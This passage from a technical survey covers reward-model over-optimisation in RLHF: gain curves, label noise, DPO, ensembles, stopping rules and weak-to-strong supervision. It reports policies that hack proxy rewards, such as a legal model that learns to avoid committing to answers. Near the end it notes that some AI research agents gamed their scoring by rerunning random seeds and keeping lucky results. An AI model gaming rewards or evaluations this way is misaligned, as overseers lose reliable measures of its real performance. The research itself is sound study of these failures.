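For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. This is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. If the curve is right, best-of-n sampling is therefore unlikely to undo all of its gains. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

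The peak is also harder to predict from rough estimates of α and β for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. Raising α/β from 3 to 4 multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 1.78 for best-of-n and by more than seven for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their policies could improve for longer. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

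The reinforcement-learning formula can't be accurate very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there. More importantly, the gold standard is a model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

### What the coefficients mean

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the proxy gain and the gold gain to independent error, which lowers α. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike the training data. The length example supports this reading. Its gold gain is 0.71d − 0.125d², which has the same form as the best-of-n curve, and it peaks at 8 nats, as the table shows.

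Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that this form holds more generally for mild optimisation. They consider a policy that makes high-scoring answers exponentially more probable, as the ideal policy under a KL penalty does. Its gold gain is approximately

A d + B d²

where A is √2 times the correlation between the two rewards, multiplied by the standard deviation of the gold reward. If the scores are symmetrically distributed, B is negative when answers with unusually high or low scores tend to be worse than average. With independent normal errors, B is zero and the gain rises in a straight line.

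They estimated A and B from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Together, A and B predicted the gain on other items better than A alone. But the tests went only as far as 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling can reach nearly twice that. A negative B shows that the gains are beginning to level off, but not that they will later reverse. In a small test with DPO, the actual gain was about half the ideal gain.

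If unfamiliar answers cause the fall, training a new reward model on the policy's latest answers should reduce it. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit by dividing a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a new reward model. Adding up the gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh labels therefore reduce the loss associated with β but leave α unchanged. The calculation assumes that both coefficients stay the same in every round.

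Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every version they tried. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results, so some of the improvement may come from having more labels as well as from having labels on newer answers.

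### Does label noise make it worse?

An experiment with error-free labels can't show whether wrong labels make over-optimisation worse. Dubois and colleagues tested that in *AlpacaFarm*. They started with LLaMA 7B, an open model that they had trained to follow instructions, and collected labels for about 10,000 pairs from three sources:

- human annotators;
- 13 simulated annotators, built from several language models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped at random;
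- a single GPT-4 annotator that gave consistent answers.

AlpacaFarm trained separate reward models on human labels, noisy simulated labels and consistent labels from GPT-4. It then optimised a policy against each reward model with increasing strength, measuring at each stage how often the policy's answers beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The win rate rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy simulated labels, but kept rising with the GPT-4 labels.

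The three curves reflect different judges, because the annotators who supplied the labels for each curve, or the same simulated annotators without the flips, also judged its results. The rise with GPT-4 labels therefore shows that GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. For a fairer comparison, Dubois and colleagues had people judge selected policies from all three groups.

| Policy | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
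|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning, noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning, consistent GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Reinforcement learning, human labels | 55% |

The uncertainty on each figure is nearly 2 points, so training on the noisy simulated labels made no detectable difference. However, the win rate according to the simulated judges rose from 37% to 47%.

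Human labels led to over-optimisation but also to the best policy. Different people's labels agree less often than repeated labels from GPT-4, but human labels more directly measure what people want. A team that stops optimising when answer quality is near its peak can therefore do better with noisy human labels than with consistent AI ones.

The 7-point gap between the two kinds of simulated label can't be attributed to noise alone, because the 13 annotators included weaker models than GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues varied the annotators and the label flips separately, using best-of-n sampling. Without flips, the win rate kept rising whether the labels came from GPT-4 or from all 13 annotators. Flips caused most of the over-optimisation, which was strongest when they were combined with all 13 annotators. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that made the win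 rate fall.

That is the flip rate in the worked example, but the simulated labels were noisier than it suggests because the flips came on top of disagreement among the simulated annotators. A single noisy simulated label differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels and 10% for GPT-4. A team whose annotators are right 75% of the time should still expect a peak, though perhaps later than in this simulation.

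### How random flips become consistent errors

Randomly flipped preference labels are independent of answer quality, but if a reward model fits them by relying on some feature of the answers, it will misjudge every answer with that feature.

Suppose the answers contain 1,000 rare bad habits, such as inventing a reference, and each habit makes one answer worse than the other in five labelled pairs. Correct labels would always mark the answer with the habit as worse. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, at least three of the five labels will be wrong for about 10% of the habits. The reward model may then learn to reward roughly 100 bad habits. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly suffers, because the habits are rare under the starting policy. Optimisation then makes high-scoring answers more common, including those with the rewarded habits.

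With more labels on each habit, fewer habits would look good by chance, which is one reason the position of the peak depends on the number of labels. The example also suggests why small amounts of optimisation may not reveal the problem. In Wu's best-of-n test, reversed labels reduced the gain, but n went no higher than 64.

### Why the two experiments differ

Gao and colleagues found a fall without any label noise, whereas *AlpacaFarm* needed noise to produce one. Both results can hold if noise makes the peak come earlier. As an illustration, with α at 1, a β of 0.15 would put the best-of-n peak at about 11 nats, which even 60,000 samples would not reach. Noise that raised β to 0.25 would move the peak to 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Noise could therefore bring a peak into the range an experiment covers when it would otherwise lie outside it.

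The experiments also differed in how strongly they optimised against the reward model. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or 10 nats, while Dubois and colleagues normally used 1,024, or 5.9 nats. The reinforcement-learning runs in *AlpacaFarm* included a KL penalty, and its reward models were larger, with about 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that larger reward models delay the fall in answer quality.

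A later experiment supports this explanation. Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design using open models, with and without 25% of the labels flipped, and sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt (8.4 nats). Without flipped labels, they found best-of-n over-optimisation difficult to observe. With flipped labels, they reproduced the earlier pattern, in which larger reward models and more labels gave better results.

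Their experiment also shows how much chance can matter. Of five reward models trained on the same error-free data with different random seeds, the one with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not lead to over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did.

### DPO and more recent models

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policy defines a reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that the policy is optimal for that reward under a KL penalty, so the same analysis applies.

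In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

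The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO. The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data don't show which formula is right for DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried penalising length. This changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the over-optimisation to how little the DPO loss restricts the policy, since it compares only the two answers in each labelled pair. The probabilities of both answers often fall during training, so unlabelled answers become more probable. The trained policy can therefore produce answers unlike those in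 the labelled data, even though DPO doesn't generate any answers during training.

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small policies judged by other models, but newer experiments have found similar patterns in other settings. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies from the Qwen3 family. The highest gold reward they could reach depended on the number of labels, whether the labels were error-free or noisy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people judged the policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the answers by step 79 but made them much worse by step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising.

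A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) deteriorated even sooner. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to avoid committing to an answer. This error was closely related to quality, since the model can't get a legal question right without giving an answer.

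The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that figure covered whole answers, accuracy could have moved at most 6 percentage points from its starting value, apart from sampling error. The logged figure is therefore probably an average per token. A team that used it as a limit for whole answers would stop its run almost immediately.

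## Setting a limit on optimisation for a given set of labels

Reward models trained on more labels withstand more optimisation, but the early experiments gave no formula for how much more. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, whereas four times as much new data helped substantially. Above 2,000 comparisons, more labels helped, but the coefficients α and β of their curves followed no clean pattern as the number of labels grew.

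That threshold comes from error-free labels. If a label that is right 75% of the time carries a quarter as much information as an error-free one, about 8,000 such labels would be needed to match it, and the team has 24,400 pairs. Larger reward models did not seem to need fewer comparisons, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results at OpenAI contradicted this.

### A law for labels and KL divergence

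In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K).

Their model treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy is independent of the rewards, and the team chooses its pairs without knowing them.

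The KL budget sets one limit on the gain. A policy that moves K nats can concentrate on roughly the best e^−K of the answers, and in a normal distribution those lie about σ√(2K) above the average. More formally, for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The labels set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other answer. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best suitable answer in the dataset, even if the labels revealed the exact ranking. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and allowing for an average answer as a fallback gives

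gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a team can get close to it by comparing every pair within a small set of answers. For example, 30,000 comparisons are enough to rank 244 answers. The logarithm of 244 is about half that of 60,000, so for large datasets this design falls short of the limit by a factor of only about √2.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Reward models are useful because a label on one answer provides information about others, but the theory captures all such transfer only through p. The theory also excludes choosing new pairs based on earlier labels. The normality assumption matters less, since the law fitted the experiments even though gold scores were skewed on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues inspected.

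The law implies that K should grow in step with log(pM), because moving further gains nothing. It doesn't give a usable value for K, because nobody knows p. For 30,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 11 nats if p is 1 and at 6.4 nats if p is 0.01. In best-of-n sampling, 11 nats takes about 160,000 samples per prompt and 6.4 nats takes about 1,600. The limits also assume the best possible use of the labels, so an actual reward model can peak sooner, as the ones trained on noisy labels in *AlpacaFarm* did.

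### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold reward across all values of n. They repeated the test with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled answers.

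The noisy tests used the Bradley–Terry labels described earlier, 33.6% of which were reversed. The table shows the share of the variation in the best-of-n results that each of four curves explains, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
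| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly separate √log M from log M, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons √log M departs from a straight line in log M by at most 4% of its total rise. For the smallest proxy, log M fits slightly better when labels are noisy, but a significance test found no difference between the two curves, with or without noise. The test favoured √log M for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

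The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs. The smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, therefore covered only two prompts, and one with 30,000 would cover 100. A team that spreads 30,000 labels over thousands of prompts might get a different curve. The smooth fit from 600 comparisons upwards suggests that newer models may not have the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw at 2,000 comparisons.

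### What the law means for 30,000 labels

If the team collected 10,000 comparisons instead of 30,000, √log M would fall by about 5%, from 3.21 to 3.03. With log M, which fits almost as well, the fall would be 11%. The case for many single labels is therefore weaker here than in the test-set argument, where tripling the number of pairs made a comparison of two reward models 73% more precise. A vote of three would need to raise the gain by only about 6% to make up for the lost pairs.

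The 5% figure assumes that the gain is proportional to √log M, but the fitted curves also include a constant. If 600 comparisons had produced no gain, the same cut would reduce the gain by 26%, and voting would have to raise it by 35% to compensate. The training experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence on this choice because they compared the two designs directly.

The law also doesn't show how much voting would help. The upper limit is the same with and without noise because it assumes that the labels reveal the exact ranking. The guaranteed gain includes a constant that depends on how noisy the labels are, but the theory doesn't determine the constant's size at realistic budgets. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the gold reward, the proof allows for a loss of about 20,000 standard deviations when ranking 244 answers, so it guarantees nothing useful there.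 The paper's appendix plots the rewards with noisy and error-free labels but doesn't report the difference numerically.

A more practical use of the law is to decide how many labels to keep out of training. Moving 3,000 of the 24,400 single labels to evaluation lowers √log M by 0.7%. Even if 600 comparisons produced no gain, the loss would be about 3%, which is small compared with the benefit of finding out when to stop optimising.

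### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty works much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that it raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but not the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. It trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1, and used a 120-billion-parameter judge to evaluate the answers. The policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every weight. In experiments by Coste and colleagues with 25% of labels flipped, a heavier penalty, with a weight of 0.2, eliminated over-optimisation but also gave up much of the gain. Weights from different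 experiments aren't directly comparable, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a reasoning model close to its starting point during offline training can make it exploit the reward more in later online training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes discouraging steep gradients instead of using a KL penalty, so that training settles where small changes to the policy have little effect. The aim is to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate without tying it to its starting point.

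Early stopping depends on frequent checks. In tests on a shared training platform, *EvalStop* (2026) saved 24% of the planned compute by evaluating after every 5% of training, but less than 1% by evaluating after every 30%. Stopping runs when the training loss levelled off was a poor substitute for these evaluations, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in healthy runs. Only about 52% of the runs stopped this way were over-optimising. Early checks matter most when a policy deteriorates quickly, as the legal reasoning model did.

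Stopping at the first clear fall in gold reward makes sense only if the reward won't rise again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, under best-of-n sampling, any bounded gold reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the good answers are those the reward model ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, plus the top 0.01%. Best-of-3 then returns a good answer 60% of the time, best-of-50 about 1% and best-of-10,000 about 63%. The single peak holds if average quality rises with rank up to some point and then falls, which is the more natural pattern. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because each step changes which answers the policy produces.

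### Ensembles of reward models

A team can train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score very differently. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, then used three rules to combine their scores. The table applies these three rules to two invented answers.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
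|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The mean favours Y because of one very high score, while both cautious rules favour X. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty and r is one model's score. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 1, this approximation is the rule in the last column, but the full formula gives Y a score of 1.2, so the approximation is far too low when one model is an outlier.

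With 25% of labels flipped, best-of-n sampling over-optimised against the mean but not against either cautious score, even at 12,500 samples. All three raised the final gold reward, by up to about 75% over the average single model, but the gold model scored the ensembles' answers higher than those of single models in only about 58% of comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large. The benefits persisted with 35% of labels flipped, and an ensemble of four or five models was enough.

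Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic about ensembles after testing them on human preference labels in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n answers chosen with a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and to 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed.

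Taking the lowest score was generally worse than taking the mean in these tests. Cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were smaller, so they may help most when individual models are unreliable. The randomly flipped labels used by Coste and colleagues would make individual models unreliable.

Ensembles did not prevent errors shared by all their members. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data were lists, compared with about 50% of the model's answers after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the original post. All the reward models had learned to favour these features, and they extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike their training data.

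Adding more models does little about this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the effective number of independent models as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

for J models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones and fifty are worth just under two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every reward model overrates lists by one point, their scores are identical to those of accurate models in a world where lists really are one point better. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can separate the two cases.

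Memory is another obstacle, since five reward models need about five times as much as one. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues used one shared model with three separate output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. This reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models. However, the gold model came from the same family as the proxies, so the test could easily have missed errors that they all shared.

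*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism to best-of-n sampling on grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving with the pessimistic version. Checking answers is a more reliable test than scoring them with another reward model, though results on mathematics provide little evidence about shared errors of taste.

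### Fresh labels on the policy's new answers

New labels can correct errors that every reward model shares, as long as annotators don't make the same errors. If the policy has started to write everything as a list, annotators will compare lists with each other and with plain answers, and their choices will show whether the format helps.

Wolf and colleagues simulated repeated rounds and found that restarting each round from the original policy was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With small reward models, combining the models from successive rounds gave no significant advantage over using the latest one.

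Each of those rounds added new labels, but a team with a fixed budget has to divide it between rounds. If it split 24,400 labels equally between four rounds, the first reward model would learn from 6,100. At 75% accuracy, those carry about as much information as 1,500 error-free labels, which is below the threshold Gao and colleagues observed. Their formula for repeated rounds also implies that the second round gains as much as the third and fourth combined. After moving 3,000 labels to evaluation, the team could therefore use 12,000 in the first round and 9,400 in the second.

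### Choosing a stopping point

The 3,000 evaluation labels are enough for five comparisons of 600 judgements each. The team could use them as follows:

1. Set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will train on. One label on each of 600 prompts is better than three labels on each of 200, for the reasons given in the test-set argument.
2. Save versions of the policy throughout training, including several from the first tenth of the run. Choose four for human judgement, each with about twice the KL divergence of the one before. Calculate the divergence over whole answers, not per token.
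3. Have people compare each version's answers with those of the best version so far, starting with the original policy. Hide which is which and randomise the order.
4. Move to the later version only if it wins at least 321 of the 600 comparisons, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the two were equally good. Stop the run after two failures in a row.
5. Compare the chosen version with the original policy on 600 new prompts. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate its advantage, and this last comparison gives an unbiased estimate.

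If perfect judges would prefer a version 60% of the time, annotators who are right 75% of the time will prefer it only 55% of the time. The rule in step 4 would detect that difference in about 80% of cases.

The rule favours stopping early, which usually loses less of the possible gain than stopping late. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence still gives 91% of the maximum gain, whatever α and β are. Stopping at twice the peak's divergence gives 83%, and stopping at four times gives no gain.

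For best-of-n sampling, a team can estimate the whole curve from one set of judgements. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n from answers with both proxy and true scores. In a simple version, people compare answers of known proxy rank u, between 0 and 1, with random answers from the starting policy. Weighting each result by n·uⁿ⁻¹ and averaging then gives an estimate of the win rate for any n. The estimates become less reliable as n grows, because only the top-ranked answers carry much weight. With 3,000 randomly chosen answers, the estimate for best-of-64 is about as precise as one from 93 direct comparisons, so the team should collect extra judgements on highly ranked answers and adjust the weights to account for the uneven sampling.

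An AI judge can evaluate the policy between human checks, as long as the team didn't train the judge on the same preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same data and with a separate language model not trained on those labels, and they found more over-optimisation with the separate model. The team can also track answer length and the share of answers that are lists at every saved version, with almost no effort. If either jumps, the team has reason to run the next human comparison sooner.

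## What human supervision can and cannot support

A reward model trained on labels from annotators who are right 75% of the time can be more accurate than any one of them. Label noise limits the accuracy that a team can measure, but it has much less effect on how accurate the learned reward can be. Shared errors are the lasting limit, because collecting more labels only reinforces a mistake that most annotators make.

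### Measured accuracy and learned reward

Against single labels that are right 75% of the time, a reward model that picks the better answer in 90% of pairs would score only 70%, if the errors are independent:

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

A team that knows q can work back from the measured score m to the real accuracy:

real accuracy = (m − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

With m at 0.70 and q at 0.75, this gives a model accuracy of 90%. The result is sensitive to q. If the team wrongly believed that its annotators were right 80% of the time, it would estimate the model's accuracy as 83%.

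A reward model can be more accurate than its annotators because it learns from many labels at once. Suppose one answer in each of 25 pairs invents a reference, and each pair has one label with a 75% chance of being right. The chance that most of the 25 labels are right is 99.7%. *CoAct* (2026), which combines human labels with a model's own, proves a more general version. Its bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, after discounting noisy ones by the (2q − 1)² rule. If flips are random and affect fewer than half the labels, enough labels will bring the error close to zero.

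### When most annotators make the same mistake

Annotators could instead be right 80% of the time on 90% of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other 10%, perhaps because the worse answer in those pairs is longer and sounds more confident. Their average accuracy would still be 75%.

| Labels per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right on misjudged pairs | Majority right overall |
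|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 83% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 86% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Majority voting reduces label errors on pairs where most labellers prefer the better answer, but increases them on pairs where most prefer the worse one. Suppose 10% of pairs are misjudged in this way, with each labeller picking the better answer only 30% of the time. With unlimited votes, the majority is right on the other 90% of pairs and always wrong on these. A reward model trained on single labels learns the same wrong preferences if it can recognise the misjudged pairs by some feature, such as length. On those pairs, the best-fitting reward for the better answer minus that for the worse one is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so optimisation will favour the worse answer.

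The pilot study would not reveal this. Two annotators would agree on 68% of the ordinary pairs and 58% of the misjudged ones, or 67% overall. The formula for independent errors converts that to an accuracy of 79%, higher than the true 75%.

Suppose each label has an 80% chance of being correct on 90% of pairs, but only a 30% chance on the rest. A test set labelled the same way would rank a reward model that copies the majority's mistakes above a perfect one. Against single labels, the perfect model would score 75% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) and the copy 79% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7). Taking the majority vote of more labels per test pair would widen the gap, with the scores approaching 90% for the perfect model and 100% for the copy.

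*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that shared causes of error put a floor under a majority vote's error rate, however many people vote, exactly when those causes can push the voters' accuracy below one half. In the example, the floor is 10%. If annotators were right 55% of the time on the difficult tenth of pairs, there would be no floor in theory, but a team would need about 270 votes on each of those pairs for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

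The labels also can't show which pairs people misjudge, because a pair on which 70% of people choose wrongly produces the same votes as one on which 70% choose correctly. That information has to come from outside the votes. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is systematically biased in some contexts. It shows that if a reliable flag identifies those contexts, a procedure can concentrate its questions there, and the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. In the example, a team that knew which tenth of the pairs was misjudged could reverse the majority's verdicts on those pairs.

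Polling several AI systems has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison with the best model somewhat disadvantages voting, because identifying that model requires an answer key. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, across several preference datasets, errors were about as correlated between AI judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones gave the most independent information of the combinations tested.

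### Students that outperform their supervisors

The most direct evidence that a model can outperform its supervisor comes from experiments in which a weak model labels data for a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct labels. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

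gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models trained on labels from weaker supervisor models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's own when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student.

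Reward modelling went much worse. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Training a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modelling. Noise in the test labels can't explain the poor result if the errors are independent of the models. If a share q of the labels is correct, the noise multiplies both the gain over the weak model and the full gap by 2q − 1, so the fraction recovered stays the same.

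Imitation of the supervisor's mistakes is a likelier cause. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students had copied some errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling task rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and recover none of the performance gap. Random label flips, by contrast, average out as more labels are added.

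Larger student models copied fewer of the errors, which is encouraging, but the experiment may overstate how well human supervision would work. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing probably represents human mistakes better than GPT-4 represented the mistakes of a small model, so human errors could be easier to copy. The strong models had also been trained on plenty of human-level work on these tasks before the experiment began. A model with superhuman abilities would have no comparable examples of superhuman work to learn from.

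*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for a given student. By this account, random misclicks are among the least harmful errors annotators could make, and a preference for longer answers is about the worst, because any language model can represent length.

Several later methods try to identify the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the weak model's internal activity which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. In related work by Afzali and colleagues, a small model's confident labels beat human ones by one measure. But *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that success on one preference dataset often does not carry over to another.

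One study trained reward models with 8 billion parameters (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (the supervisors), using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In one typical case, a student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that data, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. Another method, in which the larger model wrote principles for the smaller one to apply, produced gains of up to 9.95 points on new datasets. In the same setting, however, the student scored 15.67 points below its supervisor on the data it was trained on.

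The standard measure is fragile because it divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gap between the supervisor and a model trained on correct labels. One student recovered 1,537.5% of that gap on its own dataset but did slightly worse than its supervisor on a different one. The percentage was so large because the model trained on correct labels was barely better than the supervisor, so dividing by the gap exaggerated a small gain.

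Le and colleagues' method penalises the student when its internal representations move far from those it had before training. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

The strongest reported result comes from AI agents doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on chat preferences, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

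The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn what share of the gap each attempt recovered. The 97% therefore depends on a lot of indirect guidance from those labels, which a team supervising a model on tasks that nobody can judge would not have. Some agents also exploited the scoring, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the lucky ones.

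The best method also worked on mathematics and coding. Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the student's first guesses were poor. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on helpfulness preferences, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. This method uses the strong model's own judgement to estimate which labels are wrong, and it had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment. In production it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the model's own preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

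Together, these experiments show that a reward model can overcome labelling errors that conflict with what it learned in earlier training. They give much less reason to expect this when the errors follow a simple pattern, or when that earlier training doesn't clearly favour either answer.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

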